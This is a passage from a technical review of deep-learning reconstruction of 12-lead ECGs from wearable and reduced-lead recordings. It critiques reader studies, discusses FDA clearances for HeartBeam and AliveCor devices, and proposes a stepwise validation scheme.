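| | Physicians saw a heart attack | Physicians saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 26 | 0 |
| No heart attack | 16 | 13 |

Sensitivity was therefore 100% and specificity 44.8%. The readings were clearly better than chance, because picking 42 of the 55 ECGs at random would almost never include all 26 real heart attacks.

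The perfect sensitivity is uncertain because it is based on only 26 heart attacks. With a true miss rate of 11%, there would still be about a 5% chance of missing none of them (0.89²⁶), so the result is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 11% (a one-sided 95% bound). Specificity is even less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 28% to 62%.

The cause of the 16 false alarms is unclear. Guan and colleagues suggest that the reconstructions may contain "mildly exaggerated abnormal patterns", in which case the false alarms would be invented findings. They also suggest that the physicians may have been deliberately cautious because they saw the task as screening. Either explanation could be right, because no physicians read the recorded ECGs of the same 55 cases.

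Guan and colleagues describe the high sensitivity as desirable for screening, but the number of false alarms would be hard to manage where heart attacks are less common than in their sample. Among 1,000 people with chest pain, 50 of them having a heart attack, physicians with this specificity would raise about 524 false alarms, and fewer than one in ten of all their alarms would be correct.

The results appear under the heading "WearECG can improve the ECG diagnosis of cardiologists", but the study could not show an improvement because it had no physicians read only leads II, V1 and V5 for comparison. In two example cases of locating a heart attack, the study compares the physicians' answers with a model's prediction but does not give the location according to the recorded ECG. In one case, two physicians and the model chose "anteroseptal" and the other physician chose "septal". These answers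 agree fairly well, but they could all be wrong.

### Mason and colleagues: 238 ECGs in three versions

Mason and colleagues did include the recorded ECGs, so their study is more informative. They selected 238 ECGs, 119 with signs of STEMI and 119 that were normal or had abnormalities other than a heart attack. Two expert cardiologists had reviewed every ECG beforehand and agreed on its label.

Each ECG had three versions: the recorded one, a reconstruction from leads I and II, and a reconstruction from I, II and V3. Three other board-certified cardiologists read the ECGs. For each ECG, the researchers randomly gave one version to each cardiologist, so every reader saw all 238 patients once and nobody could recognise a patient from an earlier version. The readers did not know which ECGs were reconstructions. They worked online at their own pace, without patient information, and chose "STEMI",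 "non-STEMI" or "Unable to determine".

| Version | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | STEMIs missed per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 84.6 ± 4.6% | 68.7 ± 8.5% | 100% | 31 |
| From I, II and V3 | 81.4 ± 5.0% | 62.4 ± 8.8% | 100% | 38 |
| From I and II | 75.5 ± 5.5% | 51.3 ± 9.0% | 100% | 49 |

The cardiologists' sensitivity for STEMI was 62.4% on the reconstructed ECGs, but they also missed 31% of the STEMIs on the recorded ECGs, so the reconstruction score would be misleading on its own. Mason and colleagues suggest that the readers were cautious because they had no patient information and did not know that half the ECGs showed a STEMI. WearECG's readers leaned towards seeing heart attacks, so their sensitivity of 100% does not show that WearECG's reconstructions are better than those Mason and colleagues tested.

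Without a chest lead, sensitivity was 17 points lower than on the recorded ECGs, far more than chance would easily explain. The 6-point loss with V3 is uncertain. If the two sets of readings are treated as independent, its 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of about 6 points to a loss of about 18.

The published percentages also imply that some readings were left out. No whole number of correct readings out of 119 gives 68.7% or 62.4%, but 79 out of 115 gives the first and 73 out of 117 gives the second. These totals also reproduce the published margins of error. The missing readings were probably those marked "Unable to determine". Counting them as unrecognised STEMIs would lower sensitivity to 66.4% on the recorded ECGs and 61.3% on the reconstructions with V3, a difference of 5 points. In an emergency department, though, "Unable to determine" is safer than a wrong "non-STEMI" because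 it would normally lead to another ECG.

Because a different cardiologist read each version of a given ECG, a changed diagnosis could come from the reconstruction or from the reader. Random assignment evens out reader differences on average, but it can't show in which individual ECGs the reconstruction removed the signs of a STEMI. Having two cardiologists read some of the same recorded ECGs would have shown how often readers disagree about the same trace.

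The perfect specificity fits the earlier finding that shrinkage mostly erases ST elevation and rarely creates it. It also depends on what the 119 ECGs without a STEMI showed. Mason and colleagues do not say how many showed conditions that can look like a STEMI, such as left bundle branch block. Cardiologists can easily rule out a STEMI on a normal ECG, so a group with more of these conditions would be a harder test.

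### The 10-point margin

Mason and colleagues conclude that readings of the reconstructions with V3 are not inferior to readings of the recorded ECGs. A non-inferiority test checks whether the data contradict the assumption that the new method is worse by more than an agreed margin, in this case 10 percentage points of accuracy. The observed loss was 3.2 points, and the p-value was 0.026, below their limit of 0.05. The result would have narrowly missed the limit of 0.025 that many clinical trials use for one-sided tests like this one.

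The choice of accuracy matters more than the p-value. Half of the ECGs showed a STEMI, so accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity:

accuracy = ½ · (sensitivity + specificity)

Specificity was 100% throughout, so a 10-point margin on accuracy allows sensitivity to fall by 20 points, which means missing 20 more of every 100 STEMIs. The version without a chest lead missed nearly half of the STEMIs but was only 9.1 points less accurate than the recorded ECGs.

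The reconstructions with V3 would not pass the same test for sensitivity with the same 10-point margin. The observed loss is 6.3 points with a standard error of 6.2, which puts it 0.6 standard errors below the margin and gives a p-value of about 0.28. The study had too few STEMIs to rule out a loss of more than 10 points, but this does not prove that the reconstructions are worse.

Accuracy also depends on how common STEMI is. If 5% of patients had a STEMI, the accuracies in this study would be 98.4% for recorded ECGs and 98.1% for reconstructions with V3. A reader who never diagnosed STEMI would be 95% accurate, which is also within 10 points of the recorded ECGs.

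### What six more missed heart attacks would mean

If the observed loss is real, doctors reading reconstructions with V3 would miss 63 more STEMIs in every 1,000 than they would on the recorded ECGs, an increase of a fifth. Some of these patients would still get treatment in time, because doctors also consider symptoms, blood tests and repeat ECGs. For others, treatment would be delayed while heart muscle dies because the artery is still closed.

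Whether this is acceptable depends on what the patient would have had instead. In a hospital that can record a full ECG in a few minutes, the reconstruction only adds risk. Mason and colleagues intend it for remote places and clinics with few resources, where the alternative may be no ECG at all. Detecting 62 of 100 STEMIs there, with very few false alarms, could save lives, as long as nobody takes a negative reading as reassurance, because more than a third of patients with a STEMI would get one.

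The study does not show how much of this benefit comes from the reconstruction, because nobody read leads I, II and V3 without the reconstructed leads. Cardiologists might recognise nearly as many STEMIs from V3 and the six limb leads, which can be calculated exactly from I and II, as from the reconstructed twelve. They might even do better, since they would know that none of the leads was an AI estimate.

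### Reconstructions from EASI electrodes

In *Wearable 12-Lead ECG Acquisition Using a Novel Deep Learning Approach*, Fu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested a neural network that reconstructs the 12 leads from the EASI electrodes described earlier. They placed 13 electrodes on each person and recorded the EASI leads and a standard ECG at the same time. The input therefore came from a separate lead system, but it was still recorded with a hospital machine.

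The study covered 25 people, 10 of them healthy and 15 with heart disease. Three cardiologists read a ten-second stretch of each person's recorded and reconstructed ECG without knowing which was which. Individually, they gave both ECGs the same diagnosis for 96%, 96% and 92% of the people. The majority diagnosis matched for 24 of the 25 people, the 96% that Fu and colleagues report.

With 25 people, the 95% confidence interval for that figure runs from about 80% to nearly 100%. Only three patients had a heart attack listed as their condition, so the study provides very little evidence about heart attacks. Because the group was small, Fu and colleagues used cross-validation, which trains the network on four fifths of the data and tests it on the remaining fifth, repeated five times with a different test fifth each time. They do not say whether all of a person's recordings were kept in the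 same fifth.

In the one mismatch, the reconstruction may have introduced a false finding. The patient had returned to a normal rhythm after treatment for atrial flutter, and all three cardiologists read the recorded ECG as healthy. On the reconstruction, one saw either a harmless variant or an old heart attack, another diagnosed coronary heart disease, and the third read it as healthy.

Fu and colleagues found a similar case in a larger test on the PTB collection, where the network's input was Frank's X, Y and Z leads. The cardiologists read 61 pairs of recorded and reconstructed ECGs, and the majority diagnosis matched in 59. However, the researchers had chosen the ten seconds of each recording with the highest correlation between reconstruction and original. A doctor using such a device could not make that choice, so 59 out of 61 is a best case.

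Both mismatches were in healthy people. In one, all three cardiologists saw possible damage or poor blood supply in the reconstruction, while two of the three had read the recorded ECG as healthy. Fu and colleagues suspect that the network may have added features of a heart attack to a healthy person's ECG because its training data had 213 heart attack cases and only 57 healthy ones. Theory predicts this kind of error, but this is only one case, and the third cardiologist had also suspected damage on the recorded ECG.

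The agreement rates also depend on what counts as the same diagnosis. In a patient with a heart attack, a specialist reading the reconstruction reported an old heart attack at the front of the heart because V1 to V3 had no R waves. On the recorded ECG, the specialist reported damage in the same area because the R waves were too small. Fu and colleagues treat these as two descriptions of one injury. That is reasonable for the diagnosis, but the reconstruction made the evidence of injury look much more definite than it did on the recorded ECG.

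### Reader studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies still rarely have cardiologists read the reconstructed ECGs. Hu and colleagues (June 2026) include "clinical utility" in their title but list no such readings in their evaluation, and Lomoio and colleagues (November 2026) use a classifier to assess what they call "diagnostic readability".

In *Establishment and validation of an electrocardiogram vector-based machine learning model*, Tse, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a related problem with a larger group of readers. They converted ECGs of patients lying face down into standard ones, because a heart attack at the front of the heart is hard to detect in that position. They built the models with data from 70 people. Nine cardiologists then read the converted ECGs of 94 others, and the researchers compared these readings with those of the original ECGs. The AUROC was between 0.825 and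 0.910, depending on the finding, but the widest confidence interval ran from 0.622 to 0.956.

The input was not a reduced lead set, so the results do not apply to watches or patches. The study's design is still useful because it used separate patients for validation and reported a confidence interval for each diagnosis. Those intervals show that 94 patients are too few when only some have the finding in question.

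### When the reference is another ECG reading

Mason and colleagues classed an ECG as a STEMI if two experts had called it one. The sensitivity of 68.7% on recorded ECGs therefore measures how often a cardiologist agreed with those experts about the same trace, not how often cardiologists recognised a blocked artery. Doctors confirm a blockage with angiography, an X-ray examination of the coronary arteries.

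According to Aslanger, Yıldırımtürk and colleagues, the ST-elevation criteria miss nearly a third of acutely blocked coronary arteries and lead to emergency catheterisation for many patients without one. Meyers, Bracey and colleagues (2021) report in *Accuracy of OMI ECG findings versus STEMI criteria* that other ECG findings can identify a blocked artery sooner and more accurately. At a European congress in March 2026, researchers reported that AI detected such blockages better than standard approaches on the first ECG of patients without ST elevation, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Outperforms Conventional Diagnosis for Certain Types of Heart Attacks* (2026).

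A reconstruction might erase signs of a blocked artery that fall outside the STEMI criteria, and Mason and colleagues' study could not have detected this loss. An ECG from a patient with a blocked artery but no ST elevation would not have been in the STEMI group, and could have been among the 119 comparison ECGs. If a cardiologist then read its reconstruction as "non-STEMI", the study would have counted that reading as correct.

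The rule can also penalise a reconstruction that cardiologists read more accurately than the recorded ECG. In the other PTB mismatch from Fu and colleagues, the database listed the person as healthy. On the recorded ECG, one cardiologist saw a heart attack, another saw an incomplete bundle branch block and only one saw a healthy heart. On the reconstruction, two of the three correctly saw a healthy heart. The study counted this as a failure because the readings did not match.

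Dr. Smith's ECG Blog, which specialises in ECGs of blocked arteries, also criticises studies of computer interpretation for taking a cardiologist's reading as the truth. In one example, a blinded cardiologist read an ECG as showing only a "non-specific" abnormality. Judged against that reading, the computer's interpretation would look safe regardless of what happened to the patient.

Expert readings are a suitable reference for judging whether a reconstruction preserves what doctors see on the recorded ECG. They cannot show whether doctors who rely on the reconstruction would treat the right patients.

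Studies of the older, linear version of EASI had already used evidence from outside the ECG. *Accuracy of the EASI 12-lead electrocardiogram compared to the standard 12-lead electrocardiogram* (Drew, Pelter and colleagues, 1999) compared the two kinds of ECG in 540 patients using independent standards. *Comparability of 12-lead ECGs derived from EASI leads* (Rautaharju, Zhou and colleagues) used ECGs from 40 patients before and during the inflation of a balloon inside a coronary artery. The balloon blocks blood flow, so the researchers knew without relying on the ECG when the heart muscle was short of blood. For old heart attacks, they studied 472 patients with a heart attack documented by enzyme tests and 382 people who had not had one.

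## Studies of real devices, and what regulators have cleared

Nearly all the evidence comes from complete hospital ECGs in which researchers hid some of the leads. Only a few studies have tested reconstruction on recordings from wearables, which have their own electrodes, often in unusual places, and whose users may be sitting up at home. Two companies, HeartBeam and AliveCor, sell devices in the United States that estimate missing leads, but neither has clearance for diagnosing heart attacks from the estimated leads.

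### Why a device's own signal is harder

Hiding leads makes the test easier partly because the hidden and measured leads share electrodes. Suppose the voltage at the left-arm electrode drifts up by 0.09 mV. Lead I rises by 0.09 mV, and every chest lead falls by 0.03 mV because the left-arm voltage makes up a third of its reference. A model that receives lead I can learn this relation and reproduce the drift that is also present in the recorded V3. If a watch and a hospital machine record the same person, the watch's noise affects only the reconstruction, so all of its effect counts as error.

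The electrodes may also be in places that no standard lead uses. HeartBeam's AIMIGo is a recorder the size of a credit card. Two of its five dry electrodes touch the chest, two touch fingers of the left and right hands, and the fifth is a neutral electrode (US Food and Drug Administration [FDA], 2025). The four measuring electrodes give three independent voltages. The voltage between the two hands is equivalent to lead I, but the other two depend on where the user holds the card. No electrode touches the left leg, so the device can't calculate lead II or the limb average used as the reference for the chest leads. A network trained on leads I, II and V2 could not use this signal without further training.

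A change of posture can shift the ST segment by more than most diagnostic thresholds. Dry electrodes usually make poorer contact than gel ones, and tense hand and arm muscles add electrical noise.

Filters that remove this noise can distort the ST segment. The AIMIGo passes frequencies from 0.5 to 40 Hz, whereas Kligfield and colleagues recommended a lower limit of 0.05 Hz, or up to 0.67 Hz for digital filters that do not shift the waves in time. After a triangular R wave 1 mV tall and 80 ms wide, the simplest kind of filter set at 0.5 Hz would lower the start of the ST segment by about 0.11 mV, enough to hide a 1 mm elevation. Set at 0.05 Hz, it would lower it by only about 0.01 mV. HeartBeam may use a gentler filter, but multiplying the leads by fixed coefficients cannot remove this distortion if it is present.

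*Wireless Single-Lead versus Standard 12-Lead ECG*, a 2023 study, indicates how far a wearable's ST segment can differ from the standard one before any reconstruction. It recorded patients during a drug-induced stress test and analysed 93 of them. For the largest ST deviation in V5, the limits of agreement between the wireless recorder and the standard ECG were −0.155 and +0.145 mV. The researchers had decided in advance that differences of this size were acceptable, but such differences exceed the 0.1 mV threshold for STEMI in V5. A model that estimates other leads from such a recording starts with these differences and adds its own errors.

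The same study shows why agreement with a standard ECG is not enough. Scans showed reduced blood flow in 24 patients. The wireless recorder detected two of them and the standard ECG three, so the two methods agreed fairly well, but each missed at least 21 of the 24.

Recordings made at different times can also disagree because an irregular rhythm can start or stop between them. *Comparative analysis of 6-lead and single-lead consumer-grade electrocardiograms* (2026) covers 194 patients at an arrhythmia clinic, who used a six-lead device at the same time as the standard ECG and a single-lead device afterwards. Diagnostic accuracy was 98.6% with six leads and 96.9% with one. Some of that small difference may come from rhythms that changed before the single-lead recording rather than from the missing leads.

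The time between recordings matters even more for the ST segment. A coronary artery can close or reopen within minutes, so two ECGs taken ten minutes apart may differ even if both are accurate. Simultaneous recording avoids this problem, but the patient usually has to wear both sets of electrodes in a clinic, with staff watching. Such a setup is a fair test of the electrodes and the reconstruction, but not of a person using the device alone.

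### HeartBeam's VALID-ECG study

HeartBeam's software estimates all 12 leads from the AIMIGo's three with a personalised matrix, the patient-specific linear method described earlier. The standard ECG needed to fit the matrix is recorded on a separate machine, an EDAN SE-1515, according to the FDA's summary, and each later recording lasts 30 seconds. The software is neither a deep neural network nor a generative model, so its results are not direct evidence about models such as WearECG, which have to work on people whose ECGs were not used to fit them.

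VALID-ECG enrolled 198 patients at five US sites, and each had a standard ECG at the same time as the HeartBeam recording. HeartBeam announced in April 2025 that the study had met its endpoints, which were the mean differences in intervals and amplitudes between the two ECGs. Doctors' diagnoses from the two ECGs agreed in 93.4% of cases. An earlier pilot study of 80 people followed the same protocol. HeartBeam reports that doctors reading the synthesized ECG in that study detected arrhythmias with 94% sensitivity and 100% specificity, judged against the standard ECG.

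A mean difference is a lenient endpoint because errors in opposite directions cancel out. HeartBeam's announcement does not include limits of agreement, which would show how widely the individual errors vary.

It is also unclear how many patients the 93.4% covers. The FDA's summary gives a pivotal study population of 127 people, 71 fewer than the 198 HeartBeam enrolled. No whole number out of 127 gives 93.4%, but 185 out of 198 does. The figure could also be 356 matching readings out of 381, if three doctors each read the ECGs of all 127 people. Leaving out the other 71 was correct if their data was used to develop the software. But if their recordings were too poor to use, the result is too favourable, because people recording themselves at home will also produce poor recordings.

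If 185 of 198 patients received the same diagnosis from both ECGs, the 95% confidence interval for agreement is about 89% to 96%, and the other 13 patients received different diagnoses. Some of those differences may be ordinary disagreement between doctors. Results for each rhythm would also help, since overall agreement can be high when most patients have a normal rhythm that is easy to recognise.

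Patient-specific coefficients can also go out of date, and a patient might use the card for months after calibration. Neither HeartBeam's announcement nor the FDA's summary gives the interval between calibration and testing.

HeartBeam tested the effect of misplacing the card in a separate study of 45 people. It moved and turned the card within a set range and compared the synthesized leads with a simultaneous standard ECG. The FDA's summary reports that the study met its endpoints but does not give the range in centimetres or the size of the errors. The participants were younger than those in the pivotal study (median age 51, against 69), and a smaller share were overweight (53% with a body mass index of 25 or more, against 80%). Body shape affects where the card sits and how the signal reaches it, so the test would have been more convincing in patients like those in the pivotal study.

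### From application to clearance

HeartBeam applied for clearance through the 510(k) process, the usual US route for devices of moderate risk. The company has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. Clearance therefore does not mean that the FDA considers a synthesized ECG as accurate as a standard one.

The FDA had already cleared the three-lead recorder in December 2024. It received the application for the 12-lead software on 28 January 2025 and cleared the software 314 days later, on 8 December, according to the database entry *K250258 HeartBeam AIMIGo with 12-L ECG Synthesis Software System*. The agency had first found the software not substantially equivalent, which would have kept it off the market, but HeartBeam appealed and won. HeartBeam did not explain in its announcement why the FDA first refused or what changed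 the decision.

The clearance covers adults only, on prescription. A doctor or other health professional may use the synthesized ECG to assess these seven rhythms by eye:

- normal sinus rhythm, the heart's regular beat
- sinus arrhythmia, a mostly harmless variation in its timing
- sinus tachycardia, the same rhythm but fast
- sinus bradycardia, the same rhythm but slow
- atrial premature complexes, early beats that start in the atria
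- ventricular premature complexes, early beats that start in the ventricles
- atrial fibrillation

The exclusions are much broader and include heart attack, ischaemia, hypertrophy, conduction disorders, ventricular arrhythmias, other atrial arrhythmias and any abnormality in the shape of the waves. The software is "not intended to replace a standard 12-L ECG", and the FDA's summary advises against using it for any urgent or life-threatening condition. The recorder's description also rules out automatic ECG analysis, so the encouraging classifier results in earlier studies don't affect how doctors may use this product.

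These limits closely follow the division between timing and voltage. Doctors can identify most of the seven rhythms from one good lead, and the FDA had already cleared the recorder's three leads for non-life-threatening arrhythmias. To show that the synthesized leads help, HeartBeam would have to compare readings of all 12 leads with readings of the three measured leads alone.

HeartBeam's January 2025 announcement of its application listed atrial flutter, a fast and regular rhythm of the atria, but the cleared list does not. Flutter is harder to recognise from timing alone than atrial fibrillation, because the ventricles may beat regularly. Doctors look for small saw-toothed waves between the QRS complexes, usually in leads II, III, aVF and V1, so the shape of the synthesized leads matters more than it does for fibrillation.

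### The EASI recorder that served as the predicate

HeartBeam's predicate was the HomeTrak Plus, a recorder that uses the EASI electrodes and has a 510(k) number from 1998. Patients wore five gel electrodes, recorded their symptoms as they occurred and sent the signal over a telephone line to a centre, where software calculated 12 leads from the three recorded ones. Like HeartBeam's product, it was for assessing arrhythmias in adults.

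EASI has a longer clinical history than any neural network for reconstruction. That history includes the studies by Drew, Rautaharju and their colleagues described earlier. HeartBeam cannot rely on those studies as evidence about heart attacks, because the AIMIGo has different electrodes in different places and the FDA based its finding of equivalence on arrhythmias only. EASI also uses the same coefficients for everyone, while HeartBeam's are personal, so good EASI results during a balloon inflation would not show whether HeartBeam's coefficients, fitted before a heart attack, still work during one.

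### A three-lead wearable in 100 patients

A July 2025 conference abstract by Chmelevsky and Khamzin comes closest to testing a deep network on a wearable's own signal. They trained a network that combines convolutional and attention layers to estimate the standard ECG from leads I, II and V2. They then enrolled 100 patients and recorded each one simultaneously with a three-lead wearable and a standard 12-lead ECG. This is the right design for such a test because the network's input and the reference ECG came from separate devices.

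The correlation averaged 0.78 across all leads. It was highest in lead I (0.99), followed by V5 and V6 (0.84 each), and the mean absolute error was below 0.07 mV in most leads. BiMa-ECGSR reached a median correlation of 0.971 in the predicted chest leads when its input, also I, II and V2, came from the same hospital recordings. A wearable would be expected to lower the correlation, but the studies differ in too many ways to attribute the whole gap to it.

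It is unclear from the abstract whether these results come from the 100 patients or from the public datasets used to develop the network. Chmelevsky and Khamzin used 80% of the 41,170 public recordings for training and 20% for validation, and they report only one set of figures. If those figures come from the validation recordings, this was another test on hidden hospital leads, and the abstract contains no numerical result for the wearable.

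II and V2 were inputs, so in a test on hidden leads a network should reproduce them almost perfectly. Yet their correlations rank below those of V5 and V6, which are only 0.84. If the ranking is complete, the nine leads other than I, V5 and V6, including II and V2, have an average correlation of about 0.74. The wearable's electrodes for II and V2 may have been in non-standard places, so that the measured leads already differed considerably from the standard ones. The network might also reproduce its inputs badly.

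Either way, the results do not support the abstract's suggestion that the method could help detect ischaemia. They include no ST measurements, diagnoses or readings by doctors, although the title describes the approach as "clinically validated". The abstract also does not say what diseases the 100 patients had, which is essential for judging whether the reconstruction erased any findings.

That last problem also affects other studies of new devices. *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Wearable 12-Lead Electrocardiographic Platform* (2026) compares a wearable with a hospital recorder in 30 people in Kazakhstan, who had an average age of 26 and no known heart disease. Recordings from this group can show that the device produces clean traces, but they cannot test the platform's automatic ST analysis because there was no ischaemia to detect.

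### AliveCor's four measured leads

AliveCor's Kardia 12L comes closer to the AI methods in this field, because it estimates leads with a model trained on other people. It has five gel electrodes, one on each arm, one on the left leg and two on the chest. AliveCor's *Kardia 12L System IFU*, the instructions for use, divides the 12 leads into three groups:

| Leads | Source |
|---|---|
| I, II, V2 and V4 | Recorded by the electrodes |
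| III, aVR, aVL and aVF | Calculated exactly from I and II |
| V1, V3, V5 and V6 | Estimated by a machine-learning model |

Users can also move one chest electrode to record V1, and the model then estimates V2. The choice of V2 and V4 is consistent with the studies that found them to be the best two chest leads to measure.

The description matches Impala, a device the FDA cleared in June 2024, the same month AliveCor launched the Kardia 12L. According to Innolitics' *Impala*, a copy of the FDA's summary, AliveCor trained the model on about 110,000 ECGs recorded at the Mayo Clinic between 1985 and 2010. It then compared estimated and recorded chest leads in 3,000 other Mayo ECGs and two public collections, one of them PTB-XL. All the test ECGs were hospital recordings with leads hidden. AliveCor did no clinical testing for the application, and the FDA did not require any.

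The estimated leads tended to resemble the recorded ones, but "significant differences exist in many cases". The clearance therefore lets the device display V1, V3, V5 and V6, but not for diagnosis, and warns that it may miss findings that appear only in those leads. Doctors must not use the device to rule out any condition whose diagnosis may depend on those leads alone, such as certain heart attacks or Brugada syndrome. Brugada syndrome is an inherited disorder that can cause sudden death, and its typical ST pattern appears in V1 and V2.

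The STEMI criterion requires ST elevation in two neighbouring leads. Neither set of electrodes measures two neighbouring chest leads, because V3 lies between V2 and V4, and V1 and V4 are even further apart. A doctor therefore cannot apply the criterion to the chest leads without relying on at least one estimated lead. The device works much better for the lower wall of the heart, because II, III and aVF are all either measured or calculated exactly.

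AliveCor nevertheless advertises automatic detection of heart attacks, and its *Mobile 12-lead ECG System* lists acute heart attacks of the front, lower and side walls among the findings. This does not contradict the clearance, because the analysis software uses only the acquired leads. To detect front-wall heart attacks, the software must rely on patterns in those leads other than the usual one in two neighbouring leads. This approach is consistent with the results that Xue and colleagues, most of them AliveCor employees, obtained with leads I, II, V2 and V4.

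AliveCor says that by January 2026 more than 250 practices had adopted the system, and that it had identified over 4,000 cases of heart attack or ischaemia. The second figure counts the system's findings rather than confirmed diagnoses, and it is not evidence for reconstruction because the analysis does not use the estimated leads. By then the company had also begun selling the device in India, Australia and New Zealand, while European regulators were still reviewing it.

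The three products differ in how they estimate leads and in what doctors may do with the result:

| | HomeTrak Plus | HeartBeam | Kardia 12L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured leads | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Method | Linear, same coefficients for everyone | Linear, coefficients fitted to each patient | Machine learning, trained on other people |
| Standard ECG needed first | No | Yes | No |
| Permitted use of estimated leads | Assessing arrhythmias | Assessing seven rhythms by eye | Display only |

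### Heart attacks: trials and regulatory status

As of early December 2026, no regulator in the United States or elsewhere is known to have cleared the diagnosis of ischaemia from leads estimated by a deep generative model. HeartBeam's linear method has no clearance for diagnosing ischaemia either. HospiMedica's *Handheld ECG Algorithm Shows Promise for At-Home Heart Attack Risk Assessment* (2026) confirms that the company's heart-attack algorithm is not available in any market.

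HeartBeam is working towards such a clearance. In a study published in *JACC: Advances*, an algorithm combined the device's ECG with the patient's symptoms and risk factors. HeartBeam reports that the algorithm's false-positive rate was 19.8%, compared with 55.6% for a panel of physicians. This result is for the whole combination, so it does not show how much the ECG contributed or whether synthesized leads would show a heart attack correctly.

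Two larger studies may provide more evidence. ALIGN-ACS enrolled 134 people who came to emergency departments in Belgrade with chest pain. Each had a standard ECG and a HeartBeam recording, and the researchers compare both with the diagnosis at discharge, according to HeartBeam (2026). The discharge diagnosis is a better reference than another reading of the ECG. HeartBeam scheduled the results for TCT, a cardiology congress held from 31 October to 3 November 2026. The Indonesian government supports the second study, HEADSTART-ACS. Its target is 500 patients, and more than half had enrolled by August.

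In ALIGN-ACS, patients made the HeartBeam recording within minutes of the standard ECG, not at the same time, according to the registry entry in Tundra Space's *ALIGN-ACS Pilot Study*. The two could therefore disagree because the ST segment changed in between. The study's official title refers to the "3-Lead ECG System". If the readers or algorithm use the three measured leads, a good result would support the device but not its synthesis of the other leads.

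The number of heart attacks among the 134 patients will also limit the precision. If 40 patients had one and the device detected 36, the sensitivity would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 77% to 96%. HeartBeam treats these studies as preparation for a pivotal US study, after which it intends to ask the FDA for a heart-attack indication. It is also testing a patch in about 50 people at high risk of coronary disease. The patch records one lead continuously and 12 leads on demand, and HeartBeam hopes it will detect ischaemia.

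In September 2026, Powerful Medical (2026) announced that the FDA had authorised its Queen of Hearts model to detect acute heart attacks that need urgent review by a cardiologist. The FDA used the De Novo process, which is for new kinds of device that have no predicate. The model interprets ECGs and does not estimate unrecorded leads. Using it on reconstructed ECGs would need separate evidence, because a detector cannot recover an ST elevation that the reconstruction has erased.

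## How to validate a reconstruction before diagnostic use

None of the studies described so far follows a reconstruction from a wearable's own electrodes to a diagnosis that doctors confirmed without the ECG. The steps below would do so. They start with tests that need only stored recordings, so that a weak model fails before anyone relies on it. Standards and regulators require only small parts of this sequence, which the last column distinguishes from the parts that are only proposed.

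| Step | Measure | Comparator | What counts as failure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the use | Diagnosis, patients, lead set, device, model version | None | Any of these changes after testing | Companies must state an intended use; the rest is a proposal |
| 2. Score the waveforms | Error in mV in each predicted lead | Exact limb leads plus a linear filter | The model does no better than the comparator | Proposal |
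| 3. Compare clinical measurements | Limits of agreement for wave heights, ST levels and intervals | The same measurements on the recorded ECG | Errors exceed limits set in advance, in any diagnosis or patient group | The IEC standard tests measurement accuracy on reference signals; the rest is a proposal |
| 4. Apply diagnostic criteria | Erased and invented findings | The recorded ECG | Either rate could exceed its limit | Proposal |
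| 5. Have doctors read the ECGs | Sensitivity and specificity against an outcome independent of the ECG | Readings of the recorded ECG, and of the measured leads alone | The loss could exceed the margin, or there is no gain over the measured leads | Proposal |
| 6. Test the real device | Steps 3 to 5 in new patients | A simultaneous standard ECG and the same outcome | As in steps 3 to 5, counting unusable recordings | Proposal |

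### Fix the use, the lead set and the device

Before looking at the test data, developers should write down a claim specific enough to test, such as that the system shows ST elevation in V1 to V4 in adults with chest pain who are lying still, using leads I, II and V2 from one particular patch. "Detects heart attacks" is too vague. Developers should also record the model version and, if the model draws random samples, the number of samples and the seed. The results don't apply to a model retrained after the test.

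Results for one lead set are weak evidence about another. Gregg, Zhou and colleagues (2008), in *Where do derived precordial leads fail?*, compared diagnoses from reconstructed and recorded chest leads. With V2 and V5 as the measured pair, the reconstructions did worse on diagnoses for which V1 is important, such as atrial arrhythmias, enlarged atria and bundle branch blocks. With V1 and V4, they were less sensitive to heart attacks at the front of the heart, left bundle branch block and hypertrophy. A device could therefore pass validation for one diagnosis and fail it for another, so any claim of reliability should name each diagnosis separately.

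Developers should choose the test patients just as carefully. ESC's *ECG Analysis to Predict Cardiovascular Diseases*, an opinion piece rather than European Society of Cardiology (ESC) policy, discusses a classifier of ECG printouts with a reported accuracy of 99.29%. Most of the heart attack ECGs in its data showed an obvious STEMI, which doctors can recognise without AI. The ECGs also came from machines with different filter settings, 100 Hz in one dataset and 25 Hz in earlier ones, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognise the machine.

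A reconstruction test is weak if its heart attack patients all have large ST elevations or all come from one hospital. It needs borderline cases and ECGs that look like a heart attack from patients who aren't having one. It should also include patients from hospitals that contributed no training data.

### Score the predicted leads in millivolts

The waveform test should cover only leads that the device neither records nor can calculate exactly. If it records I and II, only chest leads need testing. The network should be compared with a method that calculates the limb leads exactly and estimates the chest leads with a linear filter, using the same training recordings and inputs as the network. Lomoio and colleagues used this comparator. If the network does no better than the filter in the leads that the diagnosis needs, developers should use the filter because it is much easier to inspect.

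Validation has to measure errors in millivolts, on a scale that the device could work out. Lomoio and colleagues stored the mean and SD of each rescaled lead, and they suggest using these to restore the voltages in later work. That would make the model look better than it is, because a device has no access to the SD of a lead it did not record. Suppose a patient's V3 has an SD of 0.30 mV, but the device uses a population average of 0.23 mV. Even if the model predicts the shape perfectly, every wave will be 23% too small, and an ST elevation of 2.5 mm will appear as 1.9 mm.

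Researchers should report errors separately for the QRS complex, the ST segment and the T wave, and give results for the worst 5% of patients as well as the median. They should calculate confidence intervals by patient, not by stretch of recording. Lomoio and colleagues cut each of 2,198 recordings into two windows but kept each pair together when resampling, so they did not treat the 4,396 windows as independent. They also excluded windows with a flat lead. On a real device, a flat lead often means a loose electrode, so researchers should report how many recordings they excluded for this reason.

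### Set limits for clinical measurements

Next, researchers measure both ECGs from each patient with the same software and calculate Bland-Altman limits of agreement. They should decide in advance how wide these limits may be, based on the clinical threshold. For the ST segment, a reasonable proposal is ±0.05 mV, half the smallest STEMI threshold.

That limit is demanding. In the normal ECGs that Presacan and colleagues reconstructed from lead I, 90% of ST errors lay between −0.136 and +0.078 mV in V4, between −0.059 and +0.073 mV in V5, and between −0.049 and +0.049 mV in V6. Only V6 comes close to passing, and these ranges cover 90% of errors, whereas limits of agreement must cover 95% of patients. Presacan and colleagues also cite the FDA's view that a 10 ms prolongation of the QT interval is clinically significant. If the limit were ±10 ms, their QT errors of −10 to +17 ms would be too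 large.

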